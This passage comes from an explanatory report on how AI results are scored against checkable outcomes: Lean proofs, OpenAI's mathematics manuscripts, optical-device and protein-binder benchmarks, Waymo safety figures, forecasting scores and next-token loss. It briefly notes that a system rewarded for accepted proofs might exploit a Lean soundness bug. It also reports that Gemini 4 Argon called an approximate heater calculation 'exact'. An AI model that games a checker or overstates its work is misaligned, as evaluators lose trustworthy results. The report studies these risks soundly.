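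People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, the result that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is 3 or more. A careless version in Lean lets a, b and c be any natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. This version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, but would reject any attempt to prove it.

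A mistake in the other direction is more dangerous for a test. If the code covered only exponents that are multiples of three, the statement would be true, but it would follow from the case n = 3, which mathematicians settled in the eighteenth century. Lean would accept a correct proof, and a careless evaluator might credit the system with proving the whole theorem.

Reading the statement can be a large job. The Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, takes more than 10,000 lines of code to state because Lean's main library, Mathlib, lacks some of the definitions. The company Axiom has used AI to produce a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The definitions that determine what the theorem's statement means take up about 5,600 lines. As of November, Xena knew of nobody who claimed to have carefully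 checked all the definitions for the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional entries on the list.

The strongest evidence that Axiom's statement is right, according to Xena, is that the system proved it. If a faulty definition had left one of the groups off the list, the statement would be false and no proof would exist. The proof does not rule out entries that don't belong on the list, however, because it would still be true that every finite simple group was on it.

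Checking an answer can also take a lot of computing power. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and when the mathematician the company asked to look at it tried to check it, his own machine ran out of memory. He succeeded on a computer with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean can also have faults. In August 2026, its lead developer publicly described a soundness bug, a flaw that can let the software accept a proof of something false. A system rewarded for accepted proofs might learn to exploit such a flaw, so it helps to run important proofs through a second, independently written checker.

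Epoch AI decided against using Lean for its open problems. Some of the problems are hard to state in Lean, and nobody can predict how much work it would take to translate an unknown solution into it. A system might find the right idea but fail at the translation, and Epoch AI wanted to measure only the mathematics. It expects Lean to become more useful for testing as AI gets better at writing formal proofs.

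A result from December 2026 concerns one of Epoch AI's problems, which amounts to disproving the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions. The conjecture is that every smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the same smooth structure as the standard sphere. OpenAI has posted six papers arguing that the conjecture is false, together with a proof in Lean. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) cites a separate build report that Lean accepted the proof of one counterexample, which would be enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers also argue that there are infinitely many counterexamples, but the theorem Lean reportedly accepted does not cover that claim.

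### The manuscripts of October 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released the largest collection of such results so far, 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model. They contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the model made at least some progress on about 9 per cent of them.

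That percentage is hard to interpret as a score because it includes partial progress as well as full solutions, and a different choice of 4,000 problems could have made it far higher or lower. The number of papers is no better a measure, because there are almost two per problem and some papers depend on others. The range of subjects is more impressive, since few mathematicians could make progress on open problems in so many fields.

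The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three came with Lean code. If OpenAI had required a complete Lean proof of each main theorem, the faulty argument could not have passed.

About 45 per cent of the papers included some Lean code, which leaves roughly 400 that people can check only by reading them. By mid-November the number of withdrawals was still three, but that number depends on how many papers experts had read closely by then, so it is not an error rate. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) quotes mathematicians advising the company as calling the release "the beginning, not the completion".

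A paper's Lean code also does not always check its main theorem. Xena counts 290 theorems with code and finds that for about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper, so the code does not confirm the conjecture. OpenAI had not said that the code covered everything. For many of the other papers, nobody had yet systematically compared the formal statement with the written one and rerun the check, although Xena saw no reason to expect failures.

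These remaining checks need much less expertise than reading the proofs. A mathematician who knows Lean can usually compare two statements quickly, and a computer checks the proof. An expert has to follow every step of an ordinary manuscript, including the signs.

### What a solution or a failure shows

A checked solution to an open problem is strong evidence that a system can do something people had not done. By itself, it does not show that the system is better than mathematicians, who also regularly solve open problems. The evidence that it is better gets stronger if many capable people had tried the problem and failed, or if one system solves many such problems in a short time.

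How hard people have tried to solve an open problem is often unclear. AI systems had solved several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős by the time Epoch AI launched its benchmark, but *FrontierMath* notes that it was difficult to tell how significant these problems were or how much effort people had put into them. A problem can stay open for decades because it is hard or because few people have worked on it. Epoch AI's requirement of two independent teams reduces this uncertainty, but each team may have spent only a few weeks on the problem.

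Failures are even harder to interpret. Epoch AI runs each model four times per problem, with a limit on how much text it can generate. A model with a 5 per cent chance of success on each attempt would fail all four times in about 81 per cent of cases, but would almost certainly succeed at least once in 100 attempts. A problem may also have no solution that a verifier could accept, which Epoch AI very roughly estimates is true of 10 to 40 per cent of its problems. With 50 problems, the highest possible total would then be between 30 and 45. If progress stopped at 32, nobody could tell whether the systems had reached their limit or had solved every problem that could be solved.

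The problems are not a representative sample of mathematics, because they mostly ask for specific objects or algorithms and overrepresent combinatorics and number theory. Epoch AI acknowledges that AI may be especially good at problems of this kind. They suit a system that can generate candidates and test them by computer, whereas much mathematical work is building theories or finding good questions. Lean widens the range of checkable problems to anything people can state formally, but it can't check whether a new theory is worth having.

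Finally, Epoch AI retires each problem once a solution is public, because another system may have seen the solution in training or may find it online. This makes it difficult to compare systems released at different times. Suppose a system released in spring solves five problems, and a better one released in autumn could have solved the same five and two more. The autumn system gets credit only for the two, so it looks worse. For this reason, Epoch AI does not publish percentage scores for individual systems and recommends treating each solved problem as a case study.

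Problems that ask for a new record could in principle be reused, as in tests that score programs by speed. Epoch AI still counts such a problem as solved once someone has broken the original record. It plans to keep testing systems against the new record, but outside the official benchmark, because fewer people will have tried to beat that record, so beating it would mean less.

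## Designs and machines scored by physical measurement

Scoring a lens, a protein or a car requires either building and measuring it or trusting a simulation of it. An AI agent can simulate dozens of designs in an afternoon. Laboratory tests take longer, and measuring a car's safety takes millions of miles of driving.

### Device designs tested in simulation

*PHYSDESIGNBENCH* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) contains 26 tasks in which AI agents design optical devices, most of them tiny structures on chips that guide or sort light. One of the simplest is a bend that takes light around a right-angled corner. The largest are circuits with nearly 500 elements, in which electrical heaters tune the optical parts and can disturb neighbouring parts.

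In 16 Design tasks, the agent receives a specification and chooses its own solution. In the other 10, called Reimplementation tasks, it receives a paper about a device and tries to match or beat the device's reported performance. The agent can test a limited number of trial designs before submitting a final one. The evaluator first checks that the design is valid, such as whether the connections are correct and the heaters stay within their voltage and temperature limits. Some circuits undergo about 50 such checks. An invalid final design scores 0.

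For a valid design, the evaluator computes a cost J, where lower is better. For the bend, J = −10 log₁₀ T, where T is the share of light that gets through, so J is 0 if no light is lost. The score is

S = 1/(1 + J/c),

where c is a reference value. A design with J equal to c scores 0.5. Halving J raises the score to 0.67, cutting it to a tenth gives 0.91, and the score approaches 1 as J approaches 0. Suppose c for the bend were the loss at 96 per cent transmission. A bend that transmits 98 per cent loses about half as much light and would score 0.67.

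A bend cannot transmit more light than enters it, so the maximum score of 1 is also a physical limit. For some circuits, J also includes chip area. Every circuit takes up some area, so the best possible score on these tasks is below 1 by an unknown amount.

On Reimplementation tasks, c is the published device's value, so a score above 0.5 beats the human reference. On Design tasks, c is a fixed scale chosen for the task, so a score of 0.5 does not mean the design is as good as an expert's.

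GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score of the 11 agents, 0.474, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 0.397. Momeni and colleagues also set performance targets for each task, and an agent passes a task if its design is valid and comes within 5 per cent of every target. Three agents tied for the best pass rate, 19.2 per cent (5 of 26 tasks). GPT-6 Astra produced valid designs on all 16 Design tasks but passed only two. On Reimplementation tasks, every final submission was valid, but GPT-6 Astra averaged only 0.417, and most submissions across all agents scored below 0.5. A test can therefore allow scores well above the human reference without systems reaching them.

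The Design results are weaker evidence of how agents compare with experts. Experts showed that each task had a valid solution, but they did not have to meet the performance targets, so it is unclear how many of the 16 tasks a human engineer would pass in the same two hours or so. More time may help agents too. GLM 5.3 Flash produced valid designs on three tasks with two hours and 40 trial designs, and on six tasks with four hours and 60 trial designs.

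### How a simulator can reward a design that would fail

A simulator can be wrong about a real device because it leaves something out or because its calculations are approximate. Searching for the best simulated score makes these errors matter more, because the top scorer among a thousand designs is probably one whose score was too high. The real device will therefore usually perform worse than the simulated score suggests, even without an evaluator exploit. The best of many timing measurements is biased in the same way, but timing the program again corrects a lucky measurement, while rerunning the same simulation repeats the error.

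One of the PhysDesignBench attempts shows a similar gap between two thermal models of the same chip. Gemini 4 Argon tuned a circuit's heaters using a calculation that treated them in isolation, and described the result as exact. The evaluator's simulation included 30 heat sources and the heat spreading between them. The trial designs failed earlier checks, so it is unclear how much this simplification would have hurt the result. A real chip could differ from the evaluator's simulation in the same way.

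The PhysDesignBench evaluator rebuilds each final design from the submitted files and recomputes its performance, so an agent cannot gain from a faulty simulation of its own. But rebuilding does not correct errors in the evaluator's physics. In 15 of the 16 Design tasks, the evaluator also applies a chip foundry's manufacturing rules, which exclude shapes the foundry could not make reliably.

Some tasks also test fabrication tolerances by simulating a design under as many as 12 combinations of manufacturing conditions. Suppose one design loses 0.1 decibels as drawn but 3 decibels if its lines come out slightly too wide, while another loses 0.3 decibels either way. The first scores better as drawn, but a manufacturer would probably prefer the second. Scoring each design by its worst case would rank the second higher. Several circuits are tested only under nominal conditions, so their scores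 do not show whether the design would still work well with small manufacturing errors.

Momeni and colleagues acknowledge that a design may pass all these checks and still behave differently in a physical experiment. Only building and measuring the device would reveal an effect that the simulator leaves out.

### Proteins made and measured in the laboratory

Laboratory tests have shown how well computed scores identify working binders, which are proteins designed to attach to a chosen target. Designers usually generate many candidates on a computer and use structure-prediction programs to decide which ones to produce. *ProtDBench* (2026) compared one such program's selections with laboratory results for designs that had already passed another filter. For one target, 62 per cent of the designs the program accepted did bind, but for another only 30 per cent did.

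Laboratory results can also help an agent improve its designs. In *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026), agents designed about 1,000 short DNA strands per round and received binding measurements before starting the next. The share of new designs that bound rose from 0 to as much as 42 per cent over three rounds, and selecting binders by measurement worked better than using the computed predictors tested. The agents also got specialised tools after the first round, so the measurements may not account for the whole improvement.

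*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes the largest comparison between an AI agent and human designers. In this Anthropic study, two Claude models designed binders for 16 target proteins. The models chose where on each target to bind, ran open-source design software and ranked 30 final designs per target in each campaign. Nobody intervened in the design decisions. Two outside laboratories, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, then made and tested the proteins without knowing which model had designed them or how it had ranked them.

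One target clumped during the tests, so Shanehsazzadeh excluded its 120 designs. Of the remaining 1,320 designs, 354 (27 per cent) bound their targets. Among the designs that Claude had ranked first, 49 per cent bound. No design bound one protein, MBP. A known binder tested alongside them did, which shows that the target was working and the problem lay in the designs, but some tests had no such control.

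Claude's designs can be compared with people's for RBX1, a protein that had been the target of an open design competition. Nine of the competition's 245 designs made from scratch bound to the protein (4 per cent), compared with 28 of Claude's 90 (31 per cent). Claude's best design also bound more tightly than the competition's winner, with a dissociation constant of 3.9 nanomolar compared with 45 nanomolar. The dissociation constant is the concentration of target at which half the binding sites are occupied, so a lower value means tighter binding.

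The laboratory made the winning protein again and measured it on the same plate as Claude's. This matters because binding measurements depend heavily on the method and conditions, according to the review *Protein engineering*. The two hit rates are less directly comparable because they come from separate rounds of testing. Adaptyv Bio, which ran the competition, also found that Claude's hit rates were higher than those in all its contests when it counted only designs of the same type.

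This is good evidence that Claude beat the entrants on RBX1, but the entrants also worked with AI. *Crowdsourced Protein Design* reports that entrants in Adaptyv Bio's 2024 contest on another target, EGFR, could use any computational method, including machine learning. Claude also relied on human expertise. Its instructions were about 16,000 words long, a third of them scientific guidance, and its reading material included reports and results from Adaptyv Bio's competitions. The computing budget for a campaign against one target was $10,000. The test therefore compares an agent with people who could use similar software, and mostly measures how well each chose and ran the tools.

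Existing drugs can be a harder reference to beat. In one round of the EGFR contest, only two of 400 tested designs bound more tightly than the cancer drug cetuximab, according to *8x improvement in EGFR binding affinity* by Cradle, the company that made one of the two. Entries needed to differ from known therapeutic antibodies by only ten amino acids, so entrants could start from a successful drug. *Protein engineering* notes that AI designs often have very accurate shapes but bind less tightly than proteins improved by directed evolution, in which researchers repeatedly mutate a protein and keep the best versions. A contest's winning design could therefore still bind less tightly than a protein produced by this older method.

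Hit rates also vary a lot between targets. In *ProteoCraft* (2026), 29 of 35 designs bound PD-L1, a target in cancer treatment. In *Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language* (2026), 9 of 89 designs bound GM2A, for which an earlier campaign of 30 designs had found no binder. The second result may be the greater achievement despite its lower rate. But if the earlier method had the same 10 per cent success rate, it would have failed on all 30 designs about 4 per cent of the time.

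A protein may bind its target without doing anything useful. *Validation and analysis of 12,000 AI-driven CAR-T designs* describes a competition in which researchers put designed binders into immune cells to see whether the cells multiplied in response to their target. Only 707 of the 12,000 designs had a significant effect, and the teams' success rates ranged from 0.6 to 38.4 per cent.

Laboratories can also measure cost. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, OpenAI's GPT-5 directed an automated laboratory that made a standard test protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the best published result, from a recent report. The $422 covers the reaction's ingredients, so it depends partly on their prices. Comparing it with a published figure is also weaker evidence than running both reactions on the same plate.

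### When the measurement is the answer key

Protein-structure prediction shows how experimental error can limit a score. Since 1994, entrants in the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) have predicted the shapes of proteins before the experimental structures are public. *Validation and analysis of 12,000 AI-driven CAR-T designs* calls such contests essential to the progress of prediction models. CASP's best-known score, GDT, is the percentage of a protein's amino acids that a prediction places within a set distance of their measured positions, averaged over cutoffs of 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (tenths of a nanometre). In 2020 AlphaFold 2 reached a median GDT of about 92 out of 100. The organisers informally considered a score of around 90 competitive with experiments.

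Near that level, some of the remaining difference may come from errors in the experiment. Suppose a prediction is perfect, but the experiment placed 10 per cent of the amino acids between 1 and 2 ångströms from their true positions. The prediction scores 90 at the strictest distance and 100 at the other three, for an average of 97.5. A prediction that repeated the experiment's errors would score 100. The measured structure serves as an answer key, so its errors can lower the score of a correct prediction, just as an expert's wrong answer would.

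Binding strength can be measured objectively, but only within the instrument's range. Twist Bioscience measured how quickly each protein released its target over ten minutes. If two proteins both released almost nothing in that time, it would be hard to tell which bound more strongly.

### Driverless cars on public roads

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes a running comparison between its cars and human drivers. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports that they were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 expected of average human drivers in the same areas.

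Waymo's researchers calculated the human crash rates used for comparison themselves, with a method they published in the peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). They counted vehicles in police-reported crashes in the areas where Waymo operates and divided by the miles people drove there, leaving out freeways. They then raised the human injury rate because the US road safety regulator estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported. They also gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, since some streets are more dangerous than others.

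The correction for unreported crashes moderately increases Waymo's estimated reduction. If the researchers divided the police figure by 0.68, the uncorrected human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and the reduction would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. Waymo also counts crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle, without this correction, and the reduction is again 82 per cent.

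The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US insurers, made a separate comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The three researchers read the crash reports that driverless-car companies must file with the regulator. Many reports describe minor contacts that an ordinary driver would never report, so the researchers kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Two of the three had to agree on each case; otherwise, all three discussed it.

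| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, through June 2026 | about 50 million, 2021–2024 |
| Human crashes | police reports, adjusted for unreported injuries | police reports, unadjusted |
| Area | weighted towards the places Waymo drives | whole urban areas |
| Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Human injury crashes per million miles | 3.77 | 1.49 |
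| Reduction | 82% | 81% |

Teoh and colleagues found a 68 per cent reduction in all crashes, with or without injuries. Their injury figure is based on only 14 Waymo crashes, and they did not know whether anyone was hurt in seven others. If all seven had caused injuries, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 72 per cent. The study is also not fully independent, because Waymo supplied the mileage.

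The two human benchmarks differ greatly in San Francisco. Without its correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's benchmark is about 1.3 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix, the same as the rate Teoh and colleagues calculated. In San Francisco it is about 4.6, compared with their 1.27. Much of this difference probably comes from Waymo weighting its benchmark towards dense city streets. But even against the lower human rate, Waymo's cars had 76 per cent fewer injury crashes there.

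### What critics dispute

Before the IIHS study came out, *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reported several objections from researchers. Henry Liu of the University of Michigan had not seen an unbiased analysis and thought it unfair to compare slow city driving with human driving in general. Both comparisons exclude freeways, which partly answers his objection about city driving. Other differences remain. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human crashes.

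Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University pointed out that Waymo's cars often drive empty, so fewer people are in them to be hurt. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 crashed cars were empty, and those crashes caused injuries less often. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, a reply to Zipper, notes that airbags can deploy in an empty car. The similar reduction in airbag crashes therefore suggests that empty cars explain only a small part of the result.

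Missy Cummings of George Mason University questioned the role of staff who help the cars remotely. Waymo says an outside audit found that its remote assistance follows industry best practice. The crash rate still measures the cars and these staff together, so it does not show how safely the software would drive without them. Koopman also argued that companies should restart the count after major software updates, because the record combines many versions and a new one could be worse. But restarting would leave fewer miles for judging each version.

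It is not yet clear whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Zipper quoted a calculation made when Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles and been involved in two fatal crashes, or one per 64 million miles. Americans drive about 80 million miles per death, which made Waymo look worse. The Argument objected that the first figure counts vehicles involved in fatal crashes, while the second counts deaths. If two cars each drive 100,000 miles and then collide, killing one person, that is 200,000 miles per death but 100,000 per vehicle involved. The Argument estimates that human drivers cover 56 million miles per involvement, slightly less than Waymo's 64 million. Two crashes are too few for either calculation to show much, and Waymo agrees that it needs more miles to judge deaths separately. Koopman estimates that it would take about 2 billion miles.

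Other companies are harder to assess because they do not publish comparable mileage. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that there is no common standard for judging their safety claims, and IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) calls for better national data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types. In Waymo's figures, for example, intersection crashes make up about 40 per cent of the human injury crashes listed by type, but only 9 per cent of Waymo's own. This suggests that Waymo's cars are relatively good at intersections, but it cannot show that they crash less overall. An average can also hide conditions in which automated vehicles do worse. A study of automated vehicles in general, described in Gizmodo's *Maybe We Should Pump the Brakes*, found that they had fewer accidents than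 human drivers overall, but that their accident rate at dawn and dusk was 5.25 times as high.

Waymo compares its cars with the average human driver, a benchmark that includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. Beating that average makes roads safer if the cars replace typical human driving, but it does not show that the cars are better than the best drivers. Waymo has also compared its software with a model of a sober, attentive driver, but there is no crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Professional drivers would be another demanding benchmark. In the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, Miller quotes a report that Waymo has a higher rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths than New York's for-hire fleet. Miller rejects that finding, and Waymo says public data do not yet allow a reliable comparison with taxi or ride-hailing drivers.

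## Predictions scored by what happened

Nobody can write an answer key for an election that has not happened yet. Forecasters state how likely each result is, and evaluators score those forecasts against the actual result. The event's predictability limits how well forecasters can score, but as with a laboratory measurement, expert knowledge does not.

Most forecasts are probabilities, so testers need a rule that turns a probability and an outcome into a score. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed one in 1950 that is still widely used. If a forecaster gives an event the probability q, the penalty is (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it does not. A forecast of 0.9 receives a penalty of 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not.

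If the event's true probability is p, the average penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term on the right is the forecaster's error, which is zero only when q equals p. Forecasters therefore expect the lowest penalty when they report what they believe, and a rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Other rules can reward exaggeration. If the penalty were the distance between forecast and outcome, someone who believed in a 70 per cent chance would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70 per cent and 0.30 for reporting 100 per cent.

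The second term does not depend on the forecast at all. For p = 0.7, the average penalties are as follows.

| Forecast | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 (the true probability) | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 |

Even a perfect forecaster averages 0.21 on such questions, so that is the optimum. On real questions nobody knows p, so nobody knows the optimum either. If a system averages 0.15 over a year of questions about elections and wars, a better one might have averaged 0.05, or 0.15 might have been the optimum. The optimum also depends on what forecasters can find out, since a new poll can make an election easier to predict.

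Testers can still compare forecasters by giving them the same questions, because the second term is then the same for everyone. But they need a lot of questions. Suppose 50 unrelated events each have a true probability of 0.7, and one forecaster says 0.70 every time while another says 0.75. The second will finish ahead about a third of the time. The expected gap between their scores would reach twice its standard error only after about 1,300 such questions.

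### Forecasting contests

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes the Metaculus Cup, run by the forecasting website Metaculus, as a seasonal contest in which people and AI systems answer about fifty questions, such as who will win an election in Nepal. In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places. No AI had won before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). In the previous cup, people took the top two places and an AI from the company Preseen came third.

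Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. On questions from May to August 2026, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) treats this lead as a statistical tie.

These points come from another proper scoring rule, based on the logarithm of the probability a team gave to what happened. On a yes-or-no question, the gap between two teams' scores is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. If one team gave the actual outcome 60 per cent, a lead of 0.26 points over it is like giving that outcome 60.2 per cent, and a lead of 20 points is like giving it 73 per cent.

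The professionals led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Metaculus reported leads of 11.3, 8.9 and 17.7 points in the three quarters before that, with no clear trend. By spring 2026 the gap had almost closed. The 2025 estimate had a margin of error of nearly nine points, so if the summer 2026 result is about as precise, either side could actually be several points better.

The cup and the team comparison can have different winners for several reasons. The cup ranks individual entrants, so its winner is usually lucky as well as good. A team can be more accurate than any of its members, so a bot that beats each of the ten professionals separately might still lose to them as a team. The two contests also use different questions, and the team contest can use more. Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament had 173 bots and 297 scored questions.

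Rankings in the cup also depend on who is counted. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a bot built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 placed 33rd among 1,130 people in the spring 2026 cup, which puts it in the top 3 per cent. But it was also 33rd among the 54 people who forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions, so nearly all the people it beat had skipped at least a quarter of them.

A system can also get a good score by copying. On some questions in ForecastBench, another forecasting test, entrants see the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. *The copier line* compares 527 forecasters with the price they were shown and finds that 442 scored worse than the price and none demonstrably beat it. An entrant who just repeated the price would have outscored most of them. If all 527 were exactly as good as the price, about 26 would appear to beat it by luck at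 the usual 5 per cent threshold.

The strongest claim of superhuman forecasting would probably come from a system that beats both the market price and a combined team of professionals over many hundreds of questions. The 2026 results are some way short of that, although a tie with ten professionals already puts the bots well above most forecasters.

### Weather forecasts

Weather forecasters get far more outcomes to learn from, because stations and satellites record the weather all day. Their forecasts are usually compared with those of a computer simulation of the atmosphere rather than a person's. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast, which learned from past weather, was more accurate than the main forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on about 90 per cent of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. A year later, probability forecasts from the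 company's GenCast beat the centre's on 97 per cent of 1,320 targets.

The record of what happened is also partly calculated. Large parts of the ocean have no thermometers, so researchers use a reanalysis, in which a simulation fills the gaps between measurements. DeepMind trained GraphCast on the same reanalysis it later used for scoring, so the model could score better by repeating the reanalysis's errors, just as a system can by sharing the mistakes in an answer key. DeepMind reduced the disadvantage for the European centre's forecast by scoring it against the centre's own analysis.

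Chaos limits how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather. Small errors in today's measurements grow until the forecast is no better than the average weather for the time of year. If the error doubles every day and a half, measuring today's weather ten times as precisely extends the forecast by only about five days, because the error grows tenfold in about 3.3 doublings. Simulations published by Zhang and colleagues in 2019 showed a similar gain and a limit of around two weeks for forecasting day-to-day weather.

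That limit is an estimate and has not been proven. In 2025 Vonich and Hakim adjusted the starting conditions they gave GraphCast until its forecasts matched the weather that followed, and the forecasts then remained useful beyond 30 days. This required knowing the later weather, so nobody could have made those forecasts at the time. The study doesn't settle how much forecasts would improve with better measurements.

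### Unpublished experiments and rolling dice

Scientists often have to guess how an experiment will turn out before they pay for it. *SciPredict*, by Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, tests models on 405 such predictions. Each question describes the set-up of an experiment in physics, chemistry or biology and asks for the result. The experiments come from papers published after March 2025, too late to be in the tested models' training data. Some questions are multiple choice, others ask for a number that must fall within an accepted range, and the rest need a written answer that a language model marks against an expert's rubric. Experts therefore still have some influence on the score, although they did not decide how the experiments turned out.

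The 15 models answered 14 to 26 per cent of the questions correctly, and human experts about 20 per cent. Assuming the experts answered each question once, the best model's lead is about twice its standard error, but this is weaker evidence than it would be if that model had not been picked as the best of 15. The models are older ones, from the generation of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models may do better, but they may also have been trained on the papers, so a fair test would need new experiments.

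The experts were much better than the models at judging which results they could predict. They were right about 80 per cent of the time on questions they considered feasible and about 5 per cent on those they considered infeasible. The models were right about 20 per cent of the time even when they reported high confidence.

Unlike accuracy, the Brier score would give credit for knowing which answers are likely to be right. Suppose an expert gives their answers a 0.80 chance of being right on a fifth of the questions and a 0.05 chance on the rest, and both figures are accurate. The expert is right 20 per cent of the time overall and has an average penalty of 0.07. A model that is also right 20 per cent of the time has an average penalty of 0.16 if it says 0.20 for every question, and 0.65 if it says 0.90 every time. The expert is far more useful to a laboratory deciding which experiments it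 can skip, even though the two are equally accurate.

Nobody knows the best possible score on SciPredict, because some descriptions may not contain enough information to predict the result. Giving the models background knowledge selected by experts raised their accuracy by only about 3 points on average.

Another approach is to pick a task that people are bad at. becose's *DiceBench*, from 2024, contains videos of dice rolls, each cut off after at least two bounces and half a second before the die comes to rest. The system has to predict the final number. Its designer set three conditions for a test beyond human level. Each question must contain enough information to beat guessing, people must score far below the best possible score, and each question must have one answer that anyone can verify.

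The published results cover only ten videos. GPT-4o was right 33 per cent of the time in ten attempts per video, and one person was right 27 per cent of the time in three attempts per video. Guessing would give 16.7 per cent. The person got 8 of 30 answers right, and guessing would do at least that well about one time in nine. GPT-4o's hundred attempts are not independent, because they reuse the same ten videos. If three of the ten dice landed on 4, a model that always answered 4 would score 30 per cent without watching the videos. DiceBench acknowledges such biases and calls the project an initial exploration.

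A bigger problem, which a larger sample would not fix, is that the video may not capture the roll precisely enough. The designer argues that momentum, rotation and surface properties are all in it, but the camera is handheld and records only 24 frames per second. A die that balances on an edge could fall either way because of a difference too small to see. If the best possible predictor were right 60 per cent of the time, systems would stop improving there, and someone who expected 100 per cent would wrongly conclude that they had failed to learn the physics. Asking for probabilities would help a little, because a good system could show which rolls it found predictable, but would not reveal the best possible accuracy.

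### Predicting the next word

Language models are trained to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. They read part of a text and give a probability to every possible next token. The text shows which token the author wrote, so the prediction can be scored without anyone judging whether that token was a good choice.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". One looks up the probability the model gave to "chocolate" after the first three words, does the same for every other token, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results. For N tokens,

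L = −(1/N) Σ ln qᵢ,

where qᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. L is called the cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity, and perplexity is e to the power of L. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, L is about 1.39 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens.

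This loss is also a proper scoring rule whose lowest achievable average is above zero. Suppose authors continue a certain sentence with "tea" 70 per cent of the time and "coffee" 30 per cent. A model that assigns these probabilities has an average loss of 0.61, and one that gives "tea" 90 per cent and "coffee" 10 per cent has 0.76. The 0.61 is the entropy of the choice, which corresponds to p(1 − p) in the Brier score. Even a more intelligent model can't reduce it if nothing earlier in the text reveals which drink the author prefers.

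The first estimates of this floor for English came from human predictions. In 1951 Claude Shannon asked a person to guess the next letter of a text until the guess was right, and counted the guesses. From these counts he estimated that English has between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of entropy per letter when the reader knows the preceding 100 letters. (A bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.) In 1978 Thomas Cover and Roger King had people bet on the next letter instead, and got about 1.3 bits. A predictor better than these people could reach a lower figure, so human results alone cannot establish the floor.

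Language models surpassed people at next-token prediction years ago. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Shlegeris and colleagues had people guess the next token of web texts. The participants were right about 29 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for GPT-3. In a second experiment, people saw two candidate tokens and gave the probability that each was the real one. The researchers used these answers to estimate a human perplexity, which was worse than that of even quite small models. The participants had little practice, and people don't normally think in tokens, so trained professionals might do better. But the gap was large, and models have improved a lot since.

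GPT-3 was nonetheless far worse than people at many tasks, such as writing working programs. A system that is superhuman at predicting text is not necessarily superhuman at the things people write about. Much of what matters also has little effect on the average loss. If one token in a thousand decides whether a proof is right, raising its probability from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers the average loss by only 0.002.

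### The dispute over perplexity as a yardstick

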